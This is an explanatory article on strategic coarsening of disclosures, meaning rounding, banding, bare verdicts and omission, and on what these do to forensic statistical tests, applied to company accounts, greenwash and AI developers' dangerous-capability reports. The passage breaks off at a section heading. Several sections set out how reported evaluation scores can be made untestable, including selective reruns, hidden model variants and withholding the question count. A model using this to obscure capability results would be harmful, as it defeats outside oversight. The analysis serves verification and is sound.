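# Strategic coarsening of disclosures in response to forensic scrutiny

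## What is strategic coarsening of disclosures?

Strategic coarsening of disclosures is the practice of replacing a detailed public report with a less detailed one because the detail would expose the reporter to detection, penalty or criticism. A company might round its figures more heavily, give a range instead of an exact result, announce a conclusion without the number behind it, or stop publishing the result at all. The less detailed report can still be accurate. The practice matters most where outsiders cannot see an organisation's records and can check its claims only by looking for statistical oddities in what it publishes, because those checks require detail. Economists and statisticians have encountered parts of the problem in company accounts and environmental reports. It could also arise with developers of advanced artificial intelligence, who test their own models for dangerous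 abilities and publish the results.

### Disclosures and forensic tests

A disclosure is information that an organisation publishes about itself and that someone could, in principle, verify. In *Greenwash*, an economic model of environmental reporting, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) count annual reports, sustainability reports, websites and fact-based advertising as disclosures. They exclude pure image advertising, such as BP's green flower logo, because a logo contains no fact to check.

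A forensic test is a statistical check that looks for signs of bias, selection or invention in published figures, without access to the underlying records. A well-known early case involved the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers once quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. *Forensic Finance* (2008) recounts that William Christie and Paul Schultz were studying how the gap between buying and selling prices moved during the day when they noticed, from the quotes alone, that dealers hardly ever used odd eighths, which made up half of the available prices. Such a pattern does not prove misconduct, but it needs an explanation.

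Other forensic tests compare two sources that ought to agree. Dartmouth's *Eric Zitzewitz* (2013), a profile of an economist who studies hidden behaviour, describes a study by Zinman and Zitzewitz that compared ski resorts' snowfall reports with those of government weather stations. Other tests, such as the GRIM test, need only arithmetic. If ten people each give a whole-number rating, the total is a whole number, so the average can have at most one decimal place, and a published average of 3.47 must be wrong, whether by accident or by intent. *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics* presents software for GRIM and several other checks. Such checks are becoming routine in medicine. The same overview mentions a coming requirement from Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, to apply a set of forensic checks in all systematic health reviews.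 Accounting researchers run similar tests on the rounding of earnings per share.

### Coarsening

The word "coarsening" comes from statistics. Bertarelli and Gardini (2026), in *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators*, use it for cases where people report a simplified version of a quantity. In their main example, people asked how many cigarettes they smoke a day favour multiples of 5 and 10, so somebody who smokes 18 may answer "20". If a respondent rounds to the nearest multiple of *g*, an answer of *y* could mean any true value from *y* − *g*/2 up to *y* + *g*/2. An answer of "20" from somebody who rounds to tens could mean anything from 15 up to 25.

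Coarsening includes much more than rounding. Any report is consistent with a set of possible true values, and the larger that set, the coarser the report. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2011) uses this approach to treat missing data as a special case of coarse data. *Handling Missingness and Censoring in Dirichlet Mixture Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by widening a range until it includes every possible value. Leaving a result out therefore counts as coarsening here, because silence is the coarsest possible report.

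The harm from coarsening depends on what readers want from the data. Rounding often changes an average little, because upward and downward errors partly cancel, but it may distort a count of cases above a threshold. Researchers commonly set the threshold for heavy smoking at 20 cigarettes a day, where rounded answers pile up. Bertarelli and Gardini point out that the estimated share of heavy smokers can then depend on which side of the threshold the people who answered "20" fall on.

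Coarsening is strategic when the reporter knows the exact value and chooses how much detail to give based on the likely consequences. Survey respondents who round, by contrast, are mostly not hiding anything. They may round more when the true number is large, so the choice to round carries some information about the answer, but ordinary memory and effort can explain that. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021), an experiment on vague disclosure, gives everyday examples of strategic coarsening. A college that ranks tenth tends to call itself a "top 10 college". Researchers often write "significant at the 5 percent level" when a result only just qualifies, and give the exact figure when it qualifies easily. In the experiment, participants could send any interval that contained the true value, so their messages could be vague but not false.

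*Strategic complexity in disclosure* quotes a large survey of public company executives in which some finance chiefs admitted that they "do not mind 'fuzziness'" when the news is bad. But precise disclosures are not necessarily candid. The business publication CFO reported on a study of earnings forecasts from almost 3,000 companies that found the relatively precise forecasts were more likely to be an attempt to manage impressions after a setback than a sign of special insight.

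### Lies, selective disclosure and omission

A developer that scored 55% coarsens its disclosure if it publishes "40 to 60%". Publishing 45% would be a lie, which here means a false figure.

Selective disclosure means publishing favourable results while withholding known unfavourable ones. Every published figure may be accurate. Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash this way, as telling the truth about a company's environmental record but not the whole truth, and distinguish it from disinformation, which is deliberately false. One of their cases is a cruise line that advertised its advanced wastewater systems when only 3 of its 26 ships had them. Another is a US government programme that let electric utilities report greenhouse gas reductions for individual projects or for the whole company. From 1995 to 2003, participating utilities reported reductions while their actual emissions rose. The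 programme's rules allowed this because a firm could report its successful projects and omit its total.

An organisation can coarsen its disclosures without choosing among results, by publishing every result, good and bad, in wide bands. Coarsening and selective disclosure overlap when an organisation omits a result. Suppose a developer runs five tests and leaves the one bad result out of its report. This is selective disclosure because the developer withheld a result it knew was unfavourable, and it is also coarsening because readers get no number for that test. If the developer had stopped running the test, it would have no bad result to withhold, and only the word "coarsening" would apply.

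American securities law makes roughly the same distinctions. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), investors sued a company whose subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. The company had not discussed a coming international cap on sulphur in shipping fuel, and its shares fell 41% when it announced a drop in contracted storage, due partly to that fuel's decline. The Court held unanimously that the anti-fraud rule at issue covers lies and half-truths but not pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing. The securities regulator can still act when a company breaks a specific duty to disclose, but a private investor suing under this rule must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Bands and bare conclusions are hard to classify under this rule because they are true but incomplete. Whether one amounts to a half-truth would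 depend on what the missing detail would have changed.

### How AI developers mark their own work

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, for example in biology or through cyberattacks. Developers publish the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, that accompanies a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such reports, concentrates on question-and-answer benchmarks in chemistry and biology. Developers also ask experts to attempt dangerous planning with the model's help and rate how useful it was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes results from both kinds of test. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark of notable performance. Anthropic ran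 most of the evaluations in the document, and outsiders did some of the testing.

A threshold is the level of a measured result at which a developer's own policy, or a law, calls for extra safeguards. In practice, developers often define their thresholds in words. Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 for one that could substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, so it applies real-time filters, access controls and protection against theft of the model, among other measures. In July 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, judged it no riskier in this respect than a model already released, and kept an existing set of protections called ASL-3. OpenAI also defines its "Critical"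 threshold for cyberattack by what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Companies use test scores in these decisions, but someone still has to judge what the scores mean.

That arrangement gives outsiders reason to run forensic tests. The developer usually picks the evaluations, runs them, decides what score would be worrying and writes the report. An unwelcome result is also bad for the developer, since safeguards take work and can block legitimate customers. Outsiders often cannot repeat the evaluations, which may involve private tests or private versions of the model, but they can check the published figures for signs of manipulation, such as impossible averages or a suspicious number of scores just under a threshold. McCaslin and colleagues warn of what has happened in other industries, where Volkswagen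 manipulated emissions testing and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. These cases are a reason to check AI developers' figures, but they are not evidence that anyone has falsified them. McCaslin and colleagues do describe AI companies testing several variants of a model to do well on general benchmarks, and they suggest that similar practices could affect safety results in future.

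### One result, six levels of detail

Suppose a developer gives its model a biology test of 200 questions. The developer's policy requires extra safeguards if the model scores 50% or more, which means at least 100 correct answers. The model gets 97 right. The developer could publish this result in at least six ways, listed here from finest to coarsest.

| What the developer publishes | Scores out of 200 that fit it |
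| --- | --- |
| The per-item file, with the outcome of every question | 97, and readers know which 97 |
| "97 of 200, 48.5%, 95% interval about 42 to 55%" | 97 |
| "48.5%" | 97, if readers know the number of questions |
| "40 to 50%" | 80 to 99 |
| "Below the threshold" | 0 to 99 |
| Nothing | 0 to 200 |

(The table takes the band to run from 40% to just under 50%.)

Even reducing the full summary to "48.5%" loses information. A model that got 16 of 33 questions right would also have scored 48.5%, but so short a test would measure its ability much less precisely. The band "40 to 50%" is one form a vague message takes in the economics of disclosure. "Below the threshold" is a verdict, a published conclusion without the figure behind it.

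The 95% interval estimates how the model would do on a much larger pool of similar questions, treating these 200 as a sample from that pool. The standard error is the square root of 0.485 × 0.515 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 48.5% plus or minus 6.9 points, or roughly 42 to 55%, which includes the threshold.

The verdict is therefore correct about the score but doesn't settle the model's underlying ability. A model that could answer 52% of the whole pool would still score below 100 on about one such test in four. A reader told only that the score was "below the threshold" cannot tell whether the model got 97 answers right or 20, and 20 would have been far below it. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report the number of questions, a summary score and a measure of uncertainty. Their sample wording gives a score of 47.3% with an interval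 of 42.1 to 52.5%. That interval would also straddle a 50% threshold, and readers would see that it did.

Developers base real decisions on more than one test, and they sometimes disclose doubts about their verdicts. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Developers also sometimes disclose unfavorable verdicts. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

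### Evasion or sound practice

A developer that reports 97 correct answers only as "below the threshold" may want to conceal how close the model came. It may also believe that the exact figure would seem falsely precise, or that publishing more about the test would help someone cause harm. Both concerns are plausible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share.

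The evasive developer and the careful one would publish the same three words, so the report alone will seldom show which of them wrote it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the model report. This would let a developer with good reasons set itself apart. Without something of that kind, readers have to look at what the developer used to publish, when it stopped, and the withheld figure itself if it ever comes out.

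## What does a forensic test lose when results are rounded, banded or left out?

A reader who knows that a model got 97 of 200 questions right can work out any coarser version of that result, such as 48.5% rounded to a whole percentage, the band "40 to 50%" or "below the threshold". A reader told only "below the threshold" can't recover the count. No test on a coarse report can outperform the best test on the finer one, because anyone with the finer report could coarsen it and run the same test.

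Statisticians know this result as part of Blackwell's ordering of experiments, which David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) states the ordering in terms of tests. One source of data ranks above another if, for every test on the second, some test on the first has no more false alarms and no more misses. A related result, the data-processing inequality, is that no transformation of the data can make two distributions easier to tell apart. In forensic work, these are the distributions of the figures an honest reporter would publish and the figures a biased one would.

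A forensic test may lose nothing when a result is banded, depending on the false alarm rate the tester accepts. Mu and colleagues describe a signal between 0 and 1 that is equally likely to take any value in one state of the world and leans towards high values in the other. Suppose a tester learns only whether the signal exceeded one half, which happens 50% of the time in the first state and 62.5% in the second. A tester who accepts a 50% false alarm rate detects the second state 62.5% of the time with either the exact signal or the banded one. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detection rate is 7.4% with the exact signal and 6.25% with the banded one.

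The ordering is also only partial, so some pairs of coarse reports can't be ranked in general. The band "45 to 55%" shows that a score is close to a 50% threshold but not which side it is on, while the verdict "below the threshold" shows only the side. Which report does more harm depends on the test.

### Impossible percentages

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) uses the last digit of a reported score to check whether the score is possible. With 200 questions, each correct answer is worth half a percentage point, so a score given to one decimal place must end in .0 or .5, and 48.3% is impossible. If somebody invents a score and picks the decimals at random, the result will be impossible about 80% of the time with one decimal place and 98% of the time with two. An invented whole percentage always passes, because every whole percentage corresponds to a whole number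 of correct answers (48% is 96 of 200). A ten-point band always passes too, because it contains about twenty possible scores.

The number of questions matters as much as the rounding. The share of invented figures that fail is roughly 1 − *Nd*, where *N* is the number of questions and *d* is the smallest step in the published figure, written as a fraction. On a test of 33 questions, about two-thirds of invented scores would fail even if results were rounded to whole percentages. On a test of 1,000 questions, none would fail at one decimal place. Averaging repeated runs is good practice, but it can make the check useless. A developer that runs the 200-question test five times and publishes the average has the equivalent of a 1,000-question test.

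Publishing several scores from the same test makes them harder to fabricate. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes software for checking the scores of systems that sort cases into two groups, such as diseased and healthy. Accuracy and many other common scores for such a system follow from two whole numbers, the number of positive cases it got right and the number of negative ones. The software searches for a pair of counts that would produce all the published scores. If there isn't one, it is certain, not just probable, that either the scores or the description of the test is wrong.

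In Fazekas and Kovács's worked example, with 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative cases, three scores given to four decimal places leave only two possible pairs of counts. Rounding the same scores to two decimal places would leave more than 2,000. Fazekas and Kovács also report that an earlier version of the method, applied to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images, showed that most ranked algorithms using figures that were not comparable.

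*mlscorecheck* (2023), which describes the software, lists three things a consistency test needs: the scores, their precision and a description of the test set. An organisation can therefore block the test by leaving out the number of questions, without changing its headline score.

These checks detect invented and mistaken scores, but not selective reporting. If a developer tried six ways of prompting its model and published only the lowest score, that score would still be a real count out of 200, so it would always pass. A score can also fail for an innocent reason. If the developer dropped three faulty questions and forgot to mention it, 94 correct answers out of 197 would give 47.7%, which is impossible on a test of 200 questions.

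### Bunching below a threshold

Selection can show up in where scores fall. The caliper test compares the number of results just above a threshold with the number just below it. In research, this is usually the threshold for statistical significance. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) explains that researchers who push borderline estimates across the threshold produce a spike on the favourable side and a gap on the other. For a dangerous capability evaluation, the favourable side is below the threshold.

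Suppose outsiders collect published scores from many models on 200-question tests with a 50% threshold, and 20 of the scores lie between 45% and 55%. If nobody manipulated anything, about half of those 20 should fall on each side of the threshold, but 16 fall below it. With even odds, the chance of 16 or more falling below is about 0.006, which would be hard to dismiss as luck. The assumption of even odds may be wrong, though. If honest scores in this range would fall below the threshold 55% of the time, because weaker models are more common, the probability rises to about 0.02.

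If the developers publish bands, the placement of the edges matters more than the width. Five-point bands that end at the threshold, "45 to 50%" and "50 to 55%", preserve the test because the counts are still 16 and 4. Ten-point bands that end there weaken it because outsiders must include every score from 40% to 60%. If this adds 20 scores that split evenly, the count becomes 26 of 40 and the probability about 0.04. A band that straddles the threshold, "45 to 55%", makes the test impossible because it contains all 20 scores and outsiders can't count how many fall on each side.

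Verdicts destroy the test in a different way. They give only the total number of models on each side of the threshold, however far they are from it, and there is no reason to expect those totals to be equal. If 95 of 100 models are "below the threshold", that may only mean that most models are weak.

Rounding to whole percentages can make the results most suspiciously close to the 50% line appear on the wrong side of it. For example, a model with 99 correct answers out of 200 scored 49.5%, which most people would round to 50%.

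Rounding can also create bunching where there was no manipulation. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2019), in *Detecting p-hacking*, examined 49,838 statistical tests from three leading economics journals. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the ones that look best. Researchers look for it in t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors), which conventionally count as significant above about 1.96. The data contained 427 t-statistics of exactly 2, just past that threshold. Some of these could be p-hacking, but an estimate printed as 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 also gives exactly 2, whatever the unrounded numbers were.

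Elliott and colleagues ran six tests on the full data as printed, and four rejected the hypothesis of honest reporting. When they undid the rounding by replacing each printed figure with a random one that could have rounded to it, none of the six tests rejected it. Rounding therefore gives an accused reporter a plausible innocent explanation and also exposes an honest reporter to false accusation. Accounting researchers who look for missing fours in earnings per share also depend on how precisely they can calculate that figure.

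A better test can recover some of the loss if there is enough data. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, measures how far the whole distribution of published t-statistics lies from the nearest distribution that honest reporting could have produced. Faridani also calculates the most that rounding could have added to that distance. On 19,155 t-statistics from economics articles, the test found distortions in all four research designs examined, however the rounding was handled.

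There are far fewer dangerous capability results than that. Faridani also shows that, when true effects vary continuously, no valid test can reliably detect selective reporting if the share of selective reporters is only about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of results. That share is less than 1% for 19,155 results, but 22% for 20. The COVID-19 study was also short of results, with only three estimates for its caliper test to compare at the usual width.

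### Estimating an average from verdicts

Some forensic tests compare averages. Zinman and Zitzewitz, for example, compared ski resorts' snowfall reports with those of weather stations. Suppose outside evaluators give a 200-question test to many models and find an average score of 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, while developers' own reports on 50 comparable models average 25%. If the developers report exact scores, the standard error of their average is 10/√50, or 1.4 points, so the gap is about 3.5 standard errors and needs an explanation.

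Reporting only whether each model scored above 50% hides almost all of the gap. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected number of models above the threshold, out of 50, is 1.1 when the average score is 30% and 0.3 when it is 25%. In both cases, the report would most likely show no model, or perhaps one, above the threshold. The chance that no model exceeds it is 32% in the first case and 73% in the second, which is too small a difference to support an accusation.

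Fisher information measures this loss more generally. It is the amount of information each observation carries about an unknown quantity, and in large samples the variance of the best estimate is one divided by the total. An exact score from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ carries 1/σ² about the average. A verdict has only two outcomes. If the chance of "below" is *q*, its information is the square of the rate at which *q* changes as the average shifts, divided by *q*(1 − *q*). With a cut-off *c* standard deviations from the average, *q* is Φ(*c*) and its rate of change has size φ(*c*)/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. Dividing by 1/σ² gives the share of information that survives:

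φ(*c*)² / [Φ(*c*)(1 − Φ(*c*))]

The share depends heavily on the threshold. The table uses this formula for verdicts and the equivalent calculation for bands, with the example's standard deviation of 10 points.

| What developers publish | Information kept about the average |
| --- | --- |
| Exact scores | 100% |
| Whole percentages | 99.9% |
| Ten-point bands | 92% |
| Verdicts, threshold at the average | 64% |
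| Verdicts, threshold 1 standard deviation away | 44% |
| Verdicts, threshold 2 standard deviations away | 13% |
| Verdicts, threshold 3 standard deviations away | 1.5% |

Ten-point bands made the GRIM test useless, but they lose little information when outsiders are estimating the average score. Verdicts, which report only whether a model crossed a threshold, lose the most when the threshold is far from typical scores, as thresholds for dangerous capabilities are supposed to be, at least until models become dangerous. If the threshold is two standard deviations from the average, outsiders would need verdicts on about 7.6 times as many models to estimate the average as precisely as they could from exact scores.

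Even 13% is optimistic, because the formula assumes that outsiders already know the standard deviation. If they don't, they cannot use verdicts at a single threshold to tell a low average with a wide spread from a higher average with a narrow one.

### Results that never appear

An omitted result gives a forensic test no digits to check and no score to count. Outsiders can notice the omission only if they can compare the report with a list, such as the developer's previous model report or a public plan of which evaluations it would run. If last year's report gave five biology results and this year's gives four, readers can ask about the fifth, but they would not know to ask about a sixth test that the developer ran privately and never mentioned. A missing result is also harder to interpret when the developer has replaced the test, because developers have good reason to retire tests that have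 become too easy.

Without a list, a tester can detect an omission only if it distorted the results that did appear. Faridani shows when such distortion is detectable. In the standard model, every honest t-statistic is a true effect plus normally distributed noise, which makes the overall distribution smooth. A researcher who runs a second analysis only when the first falls short of significance creates a jump in the distribution at the threshold. Honest results cannot produce such a jump, so with enough data a tester can always find this kind of selection.

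A researcher who always runs two analyses and reports the larger result may be impossible to detect from the published figures. If true effects follow a standard normal distribution, each figure this researcher publishes is the sum of a normal variable (the effect) and the larger of two other normal variables (the selected noise). Honest researchers could produce figures with the same distribution if the effects they studied were distributed like the larger of two normal variables, because each figure would be the sum of such an effect and a normal variable (ordinary noise). No test on the published figures could then distinguish the selective researcher from the honest ones. Similarly, a developer that always ran a dangerous capability test twice and published the lower score could escape detection if true abilities varied smoothly enough.

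Leaving results out can be just as hard to detect. In another of Faridani's examples, true effects again follow a standard normal distribution, and a journal publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance, given that result, that the true effect is positive. The published results have exactly the distribution they would have if every true effect were positive and nothing had been left out, yet a third of them come from negative effects. These examples already assume unrounded figures, so finer reporting would not expose the selection, but a record of everything researchers had run would.

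### Forensic tests of AI scores

Two studies have applied tests of this kind to published AI scores, though for general benchmarks rather than dangerous capability evaluations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models do suspiciously well on the benchmarks that developers like to report. Its authors work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which funded the study.

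They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. Each model *m* gets a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and the formula is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is now an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise as models improve.

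To look for gaming, Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks into two groups. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight major developers had publicly reported a score on it. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the groups would be similarly difficult. This left nine in the first group, and they chose ten for the second. They then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. If developers had trained their models for the popular benchmarks or reported scores selectively, the estimates from the first group should be higher.

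The study did find a gap, but it was only 0.12 units, or between two and three months of progress at the pace the study estimates for leading models. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each choice of reference benchmark. Random splits often produced gaps as large, with *p*-values from 0.1 to 0.37. The study therefore found no statistically significant evidence that developers had optimised for benchmarks or reported their scores strategically.

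This is weak evidence against gaming. A test on nineteen benchmarks could miss a moderate effect, and averaging over all models could hide gaming by a single developer. Some of the scores came from Epoch AI's own evaluations, which would reveal training aimed at a benchmark but not a developer's choice of which results to announce.

Ho and colleagues' method needs only total scores, which they preferred because per-item results were not available for many benchmarks. But the scores must be numerical, and many models must have taken the same tests. The study excluded any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A private biology test that only one developer uses, reported as "below the threshold", would contribute nothing to the analysis.

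*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines a problem closer to omission. A developer can privately test several variants of a model and submit only the best to a public ranking. That variant's lead then partly reflects luck, and outsiders don't know how many other variants were tested. The paper cites a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one leaderboard before a release and published the best.

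Because nobody outside can count the hidden variants, Yang and Chen asked how many there could be before a published lead stopped being evidence that the developer had a better model. The answer depends on how similar the variants are. Testing 27 near-copies gives luck little opportunity, while 27 unrelated models give it a great deal. If all *k* variants are really only as good as the rival, and their scores (scaled to a variance of one) have correlation ρ with each other, the probability that the best one leads by more than *m* is

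the average over *G* of 1 − Φ((*m* − *G*)/√(1 − ρ))*ᵏ*

Here *G* is the part of the lead that all the variants share, including the rival's good or bad luck. For a given *G*, the term raised to the power *k* is the chance that every variant stays at or below *m*. In Yang and Chen's illustrations, 27 correlated variants needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

This calculation needs per-item results. Suppose model A gets 97 questions right on the 200-question test and model B gets 90. If their errors are unrelated, A's lead is about 0.7 standard errors, which is too small to mean much. If A got every question right that B did, plus seven more, the lead is about 2.7 standard errors. The totals are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the per-item file to tell which one applies.

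Yang and Chen had such a file for the Open LLM Leaderboard, with the outcomes of 28,659 questions for 395 models. They examined 394 cases in which a model ranked directly above one from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if there had been no hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, while their test required 1.64.

None of the three remaining leads survived the study's main correction, which was for 27 hidden variants with a correlation of at least 0.56. The correction's assumptions did not hold for one of the three, and a cruder method that works under any correlation still supported that lead. The top-ranked model led by 2.61 standard errors. Its lead could survive a correction for 27 hidden variants only if every pair of them had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 once Yang and Chen allowed for selection's effect on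 their other estimates. On a newer version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors survived every correction they showed.

Even with per-item results, the correlation depended on how the questions were weighted and grouped. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, it was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions but 0.46 for the score that the leaderboard would use, because that score gives a short mathematics test the same weight as a general-knowledge test ten times as long. The correlation for the leaderboard score rose to 0.92 when they treated the general-knowledge test's 57 subjects as blocks rather than its questions as independent.

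Yang and Chen do not accuse any provider of hidden testing, and their data could not support the accusation, because the number of discarded variants and their scores are private. They suggest that leaderboards ask providers for the number of candidates they tested and a record showing that they fixed the list of candidates before seeing any results. They add that the declared number alone would not verify that a provider had fixed the list beforehand.

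## Why would a firm answer scrutiny with less detail instead of more accurate figures?

An organisation that expects outsiders to test its figures can avoid a failed test by publishing figures that would pass or by publishing too little to test. If the true figures are good, it has little reason to withhold them. If they are bad or mixed, accurate figures would pass any test for manipulation but still damage the organisation, because readers would learn the bad news. Giving less detail may do less damage, depending on what readers conclude from it and what outsiders can punish.

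Economists study this choice with game-theoretic models that specify what a reporter knows, what it can publish, what readers can check and which reports bring a penalty. The solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone and readers interpret each report correctly on average. A vague report must therefore benefit the reporter even though readers know how reporters behave.

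### A penalty for half-truths

Lyon and Maxwell noticed that activists often attack companies that advertise a good environmental record more fiercely than companies that claim nothing. Activists denounced BP, which publicised its efforts against global warming, at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg. Exxon, one of the loudest sceptics about climate change, attracted less attention.

In their model, a firm has two activities, and each succeeds with probability *r*. A success is worth *u* and a failure a smaller amount *d*. Everybody knows *r*, so it acts as the firm's reputation. Before reporting, the firm learns the outcome of each activity with probability θ, and outsiders can't see which outcomes it has learned. The firm can withhold an outcome but can't lie about one, because outsiders can verify anything it discloses. Investors then value the firm, which wants the highest valuation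 possible.

An activist investigates if the firm discloses one success and nothing else. If the firm is hiding a failure, there is a probability α that the activist discovers this and imposes a penalty *P*. The activist never punishes a failure itself, only the hiding of a failure behind a success. Lyon and Maxwell compare the expected penalty with the most a firm could gain by hiding a failure:

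η = α*P* / (*u* − *d*)

Most firms have an easy decision. A firm that knows only of successes discloses them, and a firm that knows only of failures stays silent. A firm that knows of one success and one failure has a more difficult decision. It can disclose both, disclose neither, or greenwash by disclosing only the success.

Lyon and Maxwell's Proposition 1 gives this firm's choice. If η is 0, the firm always discloses only the success. If η is 1 or more, it never does this. Instead, it discloses both outcomes if *r* is below 1/(2 − θ) and neither if *r* is above. If η is between 0 and 1, only firms with middling reputations greenwash. The table applies the proposition to a firm with *u* = 1, *d* = 0 and θ = 0.5, for which η equals the expected penalty.

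| Expected penalty | Discloses both | Discloses only the success | Discloses neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Never | Any *r* | Never |
| 0.25 | *r* below 0.25 | *r* from 0.40 to 0.86 | *r* above 0.94 |
| 1 | *r* below 0.67 | Never | *r* above 0.67 |

(In the gaps in the middle row, the firm chooses at random between the options on either side.)

A firm with a good reputation (*r* = 0.8) and no penalty will disclose a success and hide a failure. Investors who see one success don't know whether the firm is ignorant of its other outcome or is hiding a failure. The probability that a firm knows of one success and nothing else is 0.40, and such a firm is worth 1.8 on average, because its other activity will probably succeed too. The probability that it knows of a success and a failure is 0.08, and that firm is worth 1. Investors therefore value the firm at the weighted average, about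 1.67, whereas they would value it at 1 if it disclosed both outcomes.

An expected penalty of 1 reduces the 1.67 to 0.67, which makes greenwash worse than full disclosure. But silence is better than either. These are the firms that would be silent under this penalty:

| What a silent firm knows | Probability | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| One failure | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Two failures | 0.01 | 0 |
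| One success and one failure | 0.08 | 1 |

The weighted average is about 1.27. More than half of the silent firms don't know their results, and a firm with mixed results can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

A firm with a poor reputation, *r* = 0.4, makes the opposite choice. Full disclosure is still worth 1, but silence is worth only about 0.58, because investors expect most of the unknown outcomes to be failures. The firm discloses both the success and the failure, since only the success would surprise investors.

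The same penalty ends greenwash by both firms but has opposite effects on how much the public learns. Averaged over everything the firm might know, the number of outcomes disclosed falls from 0.80 to 0.72 for the firm with the good reputation and rises from 0.40 to 0.52 for the other. Lyon and Maxwell call firms above the dividing line "uninformed greens" and warn that activist pressure can make them "clam up".

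Near the line, a slightly better firm can disclose less. With an expected penalty of 1, a firm with *r* = 0.65 discloses 0.76 outcomes on average, and a firm with *r* = 0.70 discloses 0.60. Lyon and Maxwell offer this to explain why field studies disagree. Some found that heavier polluters disclosed more environmental information, while one found that cleaner firms did. They also cite research showing that major oil companies, on average, doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues after the Exxon Valdez spill. That fits the prediction for firms with poor reputations, though the added pages don't necessarily contain more checkable detail.

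### Penalties for silence

These results depend on the assumption that the activist never punishes silence. Lyon and Maxwell assume this because punishing a firm for withholding a failure would require evidence that the firm knew about it when it reported. When a failure eventually becomes public, outsiders learn only that it happened. The anti-fraud rule in the *Macquarie* case likewise exposes companies to private suits over half-truths but not over silence.

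Investors mark down silent firms, and more heavily when they think firms know their own results. If θ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the dividing line under a high penalty moves from 0.67 to 0.91, which puts the firm with *r* = 0.8 below it. If investors expect such a firm to disclose mixed results, silence is worth only 0.57, so the firm discloses both outcomes. As θ approaches 1, every firm with mixed results discloses them in full, in line with the older argument that readers treat silence as bad news.

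Firms therefore have a reason not to measure their results more accurately. In the model, a firm's initial value depends on *r* but not on θ, so better measurement does not raise that value. If a failure later turns up, the firm would prefer investors to think it had no way of knowing. Lyon and Maxwell cite work by Delmas, who found that many American firms declined to adopt ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. In a model by Dahm, González and Porteiro, where an agency can fine firms for withholding information, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information. Similarly, an AI developer could choose not to run a test whose result it might have to disclose.

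Penalizing nondisclosure can even reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studied a seller who may privately hold an estimate of an asset's value and must pay damages if buyers later find that the seller withheld it. Raising either the damages or the chance of getting caught makes the seller disclose less often.

An earlier draft, *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015), sets the damages at a multiple of what buyers overpaid. The damages go to the buyers and work like insurance, so buyers will pay more for an asset whose seller has disclosed nothing. The higher price gives more sellers a reason to stay silent.

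In a simplified example, an asset's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller knows it half the time. Without damages, a seller who knows the value withholds it if it is below 0.414. If there is a one in four chance of discovery and the damages are twice the overpayment, the cut-off rises to 0.449.

This result depends on who gets the money. If a regulator kept it, buyers would have no reason to pay more for an undisclosed asset, and a fixed fine for withholding would discourage it. Dye's result therefore raises concerns mainly about compensating the people who relied on a report, and much less about fining the reporter.

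### Vague claims that readers needn't check

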